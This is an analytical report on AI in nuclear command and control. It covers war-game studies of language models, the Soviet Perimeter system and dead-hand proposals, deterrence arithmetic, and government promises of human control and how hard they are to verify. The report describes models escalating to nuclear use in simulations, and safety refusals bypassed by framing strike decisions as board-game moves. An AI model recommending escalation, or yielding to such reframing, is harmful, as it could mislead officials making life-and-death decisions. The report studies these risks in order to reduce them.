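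Small changes of wording could matter almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. An officer might well ask a model to write out its analysis to check it, without expecting this to change the advice.

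### Limited use when conventional defeat looms

Leo Keay considers abstract scenarios like Payne's a poor guide to real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, he describes simulations of a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war involving Russia in 2035. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. He repeated the simulations hundreds of times under varying conditions.

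A side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in a region, not when its survival as a state was in danger. The strikes usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage. Payne similarly found that all-out war was rare and that GPT-5.2 became far more willing to use nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat, but Claude escalated about as far with or without a deadline.

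Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and from political and military analysis. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the model's source material included lessons from war games, and the model may have repeated what human players had already concluded. Other games with human players have ended differently. Proud Prophet, a 1983 US war game, ended in a nuclear exchange that left the simulated world in ruins. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. An adviser's claim that nuclear use would probably stay limited could make first use seem more acceptable to a president, and the claim cannot be checked against a real case because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other.

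### Whether these games are valid tests

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games played only by models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few works explain how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

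League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, agree that such games reveal little about people. But they think machine decisions are worth studying in their own right, because teams of people and AI may soon make strategic choices together. They also propose a different cause of escalation. In their game, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

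They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so their results do not settle the matter. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. The experiment would be cheap, and until someone runs it, nobody can say how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the games.

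The scoring in Payne's game is open to the same objection. Territory generally went to the side that had escalated further, so conceding made a loss more likely, and the absence of concessions is weak evidence that models can't compromise. Payne's best reply is that the rules did not force escalation, since the models behaved very differently under them. GPT-5.2 accepted slow losses when it played itself, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario.

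Another weakness of simulations is the use of invented countries, because models' answers vary with the country involved. Jensen and colleagues put real states into otherwise identical scenarios, and the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea. They do not call this bias, because some countries do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. When the models advised China, a quarter of the answers in a small sample mentioned China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

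Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. The lack of real consequences is also a problem in war games with human players, who know that nobody will die, but people at least bring a fear of nuclear war to the game.

A direct comparison with people would help most, but none of the main 2026 studies includes one. Jensen and colleagues left it out because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group of them. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Payne's 95 per cent is high or close to what human players would do under the same rules. Comparing models with historical decisions is also difficult, because the models may remember what happened. In Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board.

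### Language models as crisis advisers

Even with these weaknesses, the studies give good reasons not to rely on a single answer from a language model. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model gave a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know this. Asking many times would expose the inconsistency, but the officer would need a different source of advice to detect a bias that affects every answer.

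The results also undermine testing and refusals as safeguards. A model that seems restrained in ordinary testing may behave differently under a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did, and a nuclear crisis is likely to involve one. Touchent found that several models refused a direct question about nuclear strikes but answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. Military planners often describe decisions as games or exercises, so they could get past a refusal without meaning to.

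The way staff present the options can also affect a model's answer. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed choices in a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. A crisis team that gave a model a fixed list might never see such a compromise. The team could ask for options outside the list, and have people draft the concessions that no model chose in Payne's games. It would also have to test the exact system it planned to use, since instructions, documents and connected software can change the answers.

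None of these studies shows what a president would do with the advice, because no human leader received any. The effect would depend on automation bias and on who else was advising the president. The games also mostly leave out the more ordinary danger that a model with no tendency to escalate could still cause a crisis by giving false information. Krone's *Atomwaffenausgaben steigen, KI verschärft Risiken*, citing a CNN report from September 2026, describes an AI-generated US intelligence report with a false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon components. US troops were reportedly preparing to board the ship when someone discovered the mistake.

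### Why the results say little about early warning

A military might use machine learning classifiers for early warning, a different job from the one language models do in war games. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the danger that such software identifies an attack when there is none, not that it recommends a strike. A classifier learns from sensor readings rather than books on strategy, and it is given no territory to win and no deadline that could make it more aggressive. To judge it, engineers need to know how often it misses launches and raises false alarms, which war games don't measure.

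In Payne's first-strike scenario, the models receive a report that intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the enemy is about to attack, and then decide what to do. The scenario omits what would be the first task in a real crisis, finding out whether the report is true, which is the purpose of early warning.

The war-game results would be relevant if a military used a language model to turn a classifier's score into a recommendation. Engineers would then have to test the classifier for false alarms, and separately test what the language model recommends when given one.

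## Why a state would or would not automate nuclear launch

A state can automate the launch decision without modern AI. Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told Schneider that the United States could have fed a nuclear war plan into a computer "a while ago" and let it do the rest. Whether a state automates the decision therefore depends mainly on what its leaders would gain and risk.

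### How automation could strengthen deterrence

To retaliate after a first strike, a state needs surviving weapons and someone alive who can order their use and reach the crews. A rival might therefore attempt "decapitation", an attack that kills the leaders and cuts their communications before they can respond. If the rival expects this to work, the surviving missiles will do little to deter it.

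Leaders who fear that a first strike could kill them or cut them off from their forces can plan to launch on warning, which leaves only minutes to check whether the warning is real. They can authorise officers in advance to retaliate if contact with the capital is lost, and trust those officers not to act too early. Or they can build a system that retaliates without them. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist whose article RTVI summarises, considers certainty the main advantage of such a system, because the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command network failed.

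Automation might also make nuclear threats more credible. Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliation no longer protects anyone there, so a surviving leader might decide not to retaliate. A threat to use nuclear weapons first against a nuclear-armed rival is even less credible, since carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer with orders to launch would have the same effect, because it would carry them out regardless of the consequences.

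However, automating nuclear launch can influence a rival only if the rival can see that the state has done it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that software is hard to demonstrate before a war. A state that automated its forces but could not prove it would lose the ability to stop a launch and gain no influence over its rival.

### What is known about Perimeter

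The Soviet Union probably came closest to automating retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Their answer was Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers, Horowitz and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

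1. The leadership activates the system in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military's high command.
4. If it cannot, it transfers launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. If those officers decide to launch, they fire communication rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

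In this description, Perimeter falls just short of deciding to launch. It determines who may decide, and that person could be a junior officer.

The accounts disagree about how a delay of 15 minutes to an hour works. According to Horowitz and colleagues, authority passes to the bunker at the end of the delay unless someone orders a halt. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays an article in Wired, says the delay applies only if the line to the General Staff still works, and the system shuts down if no more signs of attack arrive in that time. If the line is dead, in this account, authority passes at once. The difference would matter if an accidental explosion coincided with a communications failure, because only the version from Horowitz and colleagues would leave time to repair the line.

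It is also unclear how much launch automation the Soviet Union put into service. Some former officials said it investigated a dead hand but never deployed one, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how automated it was. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) reports that Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described Perimeter as improved and working. His description does not establish whether an officer in the bunker still makes the final choice.

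The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent, but former officers explained that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders. Faced with an ambiguous warning, those leaders might have felt they had to launch at once or lose their weapons. With Perimeter active they could wait, because retaliation could follow even if they died. Such a system could therefore make a mistaken launch less likely. But the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning (Blair 2014), so Perimeter did not remove the pressure to act quickly.

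### Why Russia and the United States chose differently

American presidents also worried about decapitation, a strike that would take out the country's leadership, but they relied on people to launch if that happened. Blair describes declassified documents in which successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders rejected delegating that authority because their political system depended on control from the top.

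McGuire, the former US official, similarly told Schneider that an automated system might be preferable for Russia because it does not trust its people to use the weapons and has a less professional military. The United States is confident that its crews would obey a presidential order and has planned extensively for a decapitation strike, so removing people from the decision would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit".

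Perimeter fits this explanation only in part, since the duty officers could still refuse to launch. But the system greatly reduces how much the leadership has to trust them. They receive authority only after the sensors have detected an explosion and the line to the General Staff has failed, whereas an American general with advance authority would have had to judge whether the conditions were met. Fear of decapitation explains why Soviet leaders wanted a backup, and distrust of their own officers helps explain why they gave part of the job to a machine.

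### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because warning times had shrunk from hours in the days of Soviet bombers to perhaps six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, select an approved response and direct the forces to carry it out.

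Shanahan rejected this proposal the following month. It goes further than Perimeter, which waits for a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so a false alarm alone could set it off.

Lowther and McGiffin offered automation as one of four options. The other three were forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent; and weapons placed near adversaries to push them into arms control. They said their main concern was the loss of decision time, not which option the country chose.

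About five years later they returned to the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Under their proposal, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack during a crisis. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

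Lowther and McGiffin say AI would not have decision-making authority, because the president would already have chosen how to answer an attack, such as one on missile silos. In automatic mode, however, the software would decide whether that attack was happening, and it could be wrong. Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they did not share the same faults.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) rejected the premise that new Russian weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more warning. A nuclear torpedo could destroy a port but not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades.

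O'Brien also listed simpler ways to make retaliation likely, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and a "letter of last resort" on each missile submarine. British prime ministers write these letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, a letter records a leader's decision in advance. But the commander of a hidden submarine has time to find out whether the country has been attacked, while software responding to incoming missiles would have only minutes.

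Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. O'Brien replied that a Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are. In a war, an enemy would feed an automated launch system false data and attack its sensors and networks, so what it detected might not be real.

### Why leaders might refuse

An automatic system would also take power away from the leader who approved it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that political leaders are often unwilling to give up personal control over crucial decisions. A president in a crisis may want to wait, negotiate or answer a small attack with less force than planned. Software that follows instructions written in peacetime would prevent this unless the president switched it off in time.

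The desire for control can also favour automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that it needed only a few trusted people to operate them. This would reduce the generals' power and leave the leader in control of launch.

A leader willing to lose some control would still have to accept the risk of a mistake. American officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in time, but nobody can recall a missile once software has launched it. RAND, a US research organisation, considers a false signal from Perimeter one of three main ways an unintended nuclear war could begin.

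### A comparison of two states

The balance between these arguments depends largely on how confident a state is that its forces could retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with automation, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose that in a severe crisis a rival would attack with probability k if it expected no retaliation, and that this probability falls in proportion as retaliation becomes more likely. If R is the chance of retaliation, the chance of an attack is k(1 − R). Automation raises R from R₀ to R₁, but adds a chance f of launching by mistake. It reduces the total risk of nuclear war only if

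f < k(R₁ − R₀)

The table uses invented numbers, with k at 10 per cent and f at 1 per cent. State A has many submarines at sea. State B has a few missiles at known sites and a vulnerable capital.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliating if people give the order | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of retaliating with automation | 99.9% | 95% |
| Risk of nuclear war if people give the order | 0.1% | 5% |
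| Risk of attack with automation | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Added risk of a mistaken launch | 1% | 1% |
| Total risk with automation | about 1% | 1.5% |

Automation makes the crisis about ten times as dangerous for state A, which could almost certainly retaliate without it. State A would benefit only if the system launched by mistake in fewer than about one crisis in 1,100, and no test could establish that. Automation cuts state B's total risk by more than two-thirds.

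State B would do even better by protecting its forces. If submarines or mobile missiles gave it a 95 per cent chance of retaliating with people in charge, its risk would be 0.5 per cent, with no added danger of a mistaken launch. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise see stronger retaliatory forces as the surest way to reduce the temptation to automate. But such forces are expensive, and advances in finding submarines could make even state A less confident.

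The result also depends on the rival knowing about the system. If state B kept it secret, the risk of attack would stay at 5 per cent and the total would rise to 6 per cent. Soviet officers claimed that Perimeter made their own leaders less likely to launch in a panic, a benefit the model leaves out.

Assuming that both states have the same risk of a mistaken launch probably understates the risk for state B. A government that fears a surprise attack is likely to want a system that raises the alarm easily. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worry more about a false alarm.

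Fear can also distort the data. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to help leaders judge when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' suspicions, which the program's results then reinforced. VRYAN could not launch anything, but an automatic launch system using the same data could have started a war over a mistaken belief. The states with the most to gain from automation may therefore be the most likely to build a dangerous version of it.

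### Experiments on automated threats

A state might also automate to get its way in a crisis that it started. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this could work in *Delegating Destruction*. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected such an attack.

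The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It no longer stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might allow someone to override the computer. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of the British Parliament. Each MP read both versions in random order, whereas members of the public read only one.

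| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry out the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No; about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

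Automating the threat had a modest effect. In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one, but more than 40 per cent supported defiance in each version.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they thought Russia no more likely to use nuclear weapons in the automated version, yet were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Greater fear of an accident is unlikely to explain the result, since the MPs did not rate an accident as significantly more likely. With only 117 MPs, the difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten people, so the result needs repeating.

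The experiments also removed the main obstacle to such a threat by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. A real government would rarely have such clear evidence. The threatening state would have good reason to bluff, and it would be reluctant to share its source code because an enemy could search the code for weaknesses. Orlando argues that even a suspicion of automatic retaliation could deter an attacker. If so, a state could gain some deterrence by hinting at a system it had never built, which weakens the case for building one.

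### What this means for AI in every function

The history of automated launch counts against the claim that armed forces adopt a technology wherever it might be useful. Computers spread through nuclear command for decades, and a computer following simple rules could have ordered retaliation, but McGuire knows of only one country with an automated decision system. Even there, according to the fullest accounts, an officer makes the final choice. Most nuclear-armed states seem to have found other ways to protect their ability to retaliate, or to have accepted some doubt about it.

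People who expect AI to spread almost everywhere else in the military still oppose automating nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz call the integration of AI into military systems inevitable, but advise NATO countries not to automate launch. O'Brien expects AI to be essential for intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. O'Brien thinks software could have connected them almost at once, but still wants people to decide whether to launch.

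These incentives can change. More accurate AI would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch and weaken one of the main objections to automation, although it would not make leaders more willing to give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state might also automate if AI made conventional war so fast that the state feared sudden defeat, or if it was already losing. A state that rejects automation in peacetime could therefore reconsider during a war, when it would have the least time to test the system.

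The reasons for keeping a person in charge are also weaker once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire wants the president to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that AI would probably make many of the later decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president approving a single plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without separate approval. No US nuclear weapon works this way today, but if one did, a rule covering only the president's first order would let software carry out the later strikes without further human approval.

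## How limits on AI in nuclear command are written and checked

Most of the large nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Some promises cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information used to make it. None gives other countries a way to check whether the government is keeping its promise.

### What governments have promised

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. A month later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United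 States used similar words in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but promised a human "in the loop" and referred to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

The British strategy has the narrowest wording, since a prime minister could keep political control while software assessed the warning and drafted the options. The other two texts cover more because they include the word "informing", but the word "critical" leaves each government to decide which actions count. For example, a program that hides harmless heat sources from warning analysts might seem routine, but it could also hide a real launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herb Lin finds the statements useful but criticizes them for not defining what the human's role should be.

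The United States then asked other governments to accept the same nuclear wording, in a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the State Department drafted in 2023. The published version leaves that wording out, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a US organisation that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

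On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political understanding, not a treaty. It brought in China, but it covers only the decision itself, so either country could use AI for everything that leads up to it.

The US Congress also passed legislation in 2024. A later administration can rewrite a posture review by itself, but it would need Congress to change this law. As Kimball quotes the law, US policy is that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. This is stricter than requiring a human "in the loop", which could mean only that an officer has a chance to stop an automatic launch. But the principle applies to how the military carries out a president's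 decision, and doesn't limit the use of software to inform or advise the president beforehand.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23. It demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico, which led the negotiations, assured other delegations before the vote that the text would create no new process and cost nothing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). That made the resolution easier to support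 but left nobody responsible for checking compliance.

Russia and the United States restated their positions in reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The United States promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, but dropped the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The shorter wording might be broader, since it is no longer limited to critical actions. It might also be weaker, because one person somewhere in the process could satisfy it.

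India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. India already held this position in 2025.

The most recent call for limits came in December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty's 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons, warned about AI in nuclear command and early warning and asked all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*.

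### What the promises leave out

The table compares the texts against three of the four degrees of AI involvement: providing information, proposing options and deciding. It omits the fourth, support work, which hardly anyone wants to restrict.

| Text | AI in the information leaders receive | AI proposing options | AI deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Ruled out |
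| Joint British, French and US paper, 2022 | People involved in "critical" actions | Probably the same | Ruled out |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for "critical" actions | Probably the same | Ruled out |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Ruled out |
| US principle of positive human action, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | People must act to carry out an order |
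| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight inside NC3 | Human control and oversight inside NC3 | Ruled out, but not binding |
| Ban-treaty parties' call, 2026 | A warning about the risks | Not covered | Ruled out, but only as a request |

None of these texts bans AI from providing information or options. The broadest require a person to be present or in charge, and a government could meet that requirement with one officer who approves whatever the software produces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argued that the main international initiatives did not adequately address AI decision support. War on the Rocks warned that keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches.

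The texts also concentrate on nuclear command, but much of the AI that could affect it is used elsewhere. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast amounts of data. His statement, which Kimball quotes, does not show where the command uses them, and it is compatible with every promise in the table. Using AI to find another country's submarines would also be compatible with those promises, although it could raise the risk of nuclear war more than using AI to summarise reports inside NC3.

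There is another gap once a war has begun. The US posture review covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so officials could argue that it does not apply to targets that software chooses while carrying out a plan the president has already approved. A clear rule would specify whether a human must order the use of each weapon.

### Why supporters of human control voted against the resolution

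The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the votes against came from six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel) and from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. France and Britain voted against the resolution even though its introduction quotes their own promise of human control. The other three nuclear-armed states (China, India and Pakistan) abstained.

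RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The objection has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits for verifying disarmament but not for reducing false alarms. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan said the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and differences between nuclear-armed states in how they manage their forces and what they disclose.

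In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate said that humans would make any decision to use Indian nuclear weapons, but that governments did not yet agree on what the concepts in the resolution meant. India also thought that AI might improve nuclear command, and it objected to stigmatising a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on US protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

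The difference in scope may explain as much as these stated reasons. Most of the nuclear-armed states' own promises concern decisions, or actions they consider critical. The resolution demands control and oversight of whole systems and asks for published doctrines that put the principle into practice. A government that accepted this would find it harder to avoid explaining to others what "oversight" meant for its warning software. RSIS likewise suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

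The United States objected more broadly to international rules on AI. The Assembly also voted on a separate resolution about military AI in general, and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation said this resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. France, Britain and China neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection seems to have been to the nuclear text in particular.

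The vote therefore suggests that these states do not want other countries to define how they may use AI before a launch decision. It is only weak evidence that any of them wants to automate nuclear launch.

Some supporters were also dissatisfied. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear-armed states, which rejected it anyway. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text neglected the particular problems of human control over nuclear weapons and gave too little detail about what should happen next. It also abstained on the paragraph about technical failures, partly because the paragraph seemed to confuse the risks of AI with those of computers in general. A future text would have trouble satisfying all of these complaints, which call for different changes.

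Talks in 2026 did little to settle these questions. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session. Kimball called separate UN exchanges on military AI inconclusive. A series of summits on responsible military AI, most recently in A Coruña, Spain, covered too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear command and lacked support from the United States, Russia and China. The NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear-weapon states had still not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle of a human in the loop.

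### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Arms control treaties have usually limited things the other side can see. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, and can observe missile tests. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI is different because most of the work takes place indoors and for civilian purposes. Inspectors could see the computers, but they would have to read the code running on them to tell what the computers were doing, and a determined government could disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

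Civil and military versions can also be almost identical. A program that counts lorries outside a warehouse could, after some extra training, count missile trucks outside a base. The same computers could process salaries and rank targets, so inspectors who found them at a nuclear headquarters would learn very little about what they were used for.

Inspectors would learn more by reading the code, but the host would have to reveal secrets. An adversary could learn from the software that interprets warning data which objects the sensors have trouble recognising, and design a missile to exploit this. A government can reveal how many silos it has without telling anyone how to defeat them, but the details that prove its warning software complies may be the same ones an attacker wants.

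A simple calculation shows how little a limited inspection would achieve. If inspectors examine n of N systems at random, and recognise a forbidden program with probability r when they see it, their chance of finding a single hidden program is

r × n / N

The US system has an estimated 250 parts. If inspectors could examine 25 of them and recognised a disguised program half the time, they would find it in one inspection out of 20. If ten systems each contained such a program, inspectors would find at least one about 40 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the host country gives inspectors a complete list of parts and lets them choose freely which to examine.

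An inspection's result would also go out of date quickly. A silo takes long enough to build that satellites can detect the work, but an engineer can install new software within hours of the inspectors leaving. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint, a number calculated from the program's code that changes if the code does. A matching fingerprint on their next visit would show that the program was the same. They would still have to trust the machine that calculated the number, and the check wouldn't cover computers in other buildings.

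The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reports that non-nuclear states share this worry. These states argue that the lack of verification worsens the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look threatening to others and prompt them to take their own.

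A rule needs more verification the more a state could gain by breaking it. A state that secretly kept an AI system for tracking submarines might be able to destroy its rival's forces, so the rival would be foolish to rely on a promise it could not check. Lin's pessimism is most convincing in this case. A state that secretly automated its launch decisions would usually gain much less, because a secret system cannot deter anyone. Most states with secure forces have reason to keep a promise not to automate those decisions, even if nobody inspects them.

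### A rule about launch procedures

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by not mentioning AI. It might require an authorised leader to order every launch, and at least two people at the launch site to carry out the order by hand. The rule would apply equally to a language model, a 1970s computer and a mechanical timer, so negotiators would not have to agree on what AI is. It would also not affect civilian industry, because nuclear launch procedures have no civilian use.

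Secrecy would still make the limits hard to check. A government could invite foreign observers to an exercise and let them watch crews check a message and turn their keys. But the observers would see only the route it chose to show them, and there might be a second, automatic one. The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter, its system for passing launch authority to duty officers after an attack. To rule out anything similar, inspectors would have to trace every path by which an order could reach a missile. They would then know how to disable the missiles, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow.

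A rule about procedures is therefore easier to write and harder to misunderstand, but only a little easier for other countries to verify. Its best protection is that most states already prefer to do what it requires. A state that fears it could not retaliate after a surprise attack is the exception, because it has the most to gain from automation and the strongest reason to hide it.

Such a rule would also cover only AI that makes decisions. A president could follow it while relying on software that had misread a warning. A clear rule is harder to write for the uses governments are still developing than for the one they already reject.

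Kimball proposes "firebreaks" that would go further. Nuclear-armed states would build automatic barriers into their command systems to stop any escalation that no person had approved. AI that helps with early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Software would not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones during a war.

A country's own inspectors could check the physical gap by looking for a connection, much as they check the barriers inside a warhead. The ban on using AI to select targets would be harder to enforce. A planner could ask a chatbot on an office computer which bases matter most, then type the answer into the approved planning system, and inspecting that system would not reveal this. The military would also lose more from this ban than from the physical gap, because US commanders have asked for AI tools to support decisions, while hardly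 any want AI to launch weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Firebreaks are one attempt to do this. They would probably work better as rules that each country enforces at home than as treaty terms that depend on foreign inspection.

### Lin's principles for restraint at home

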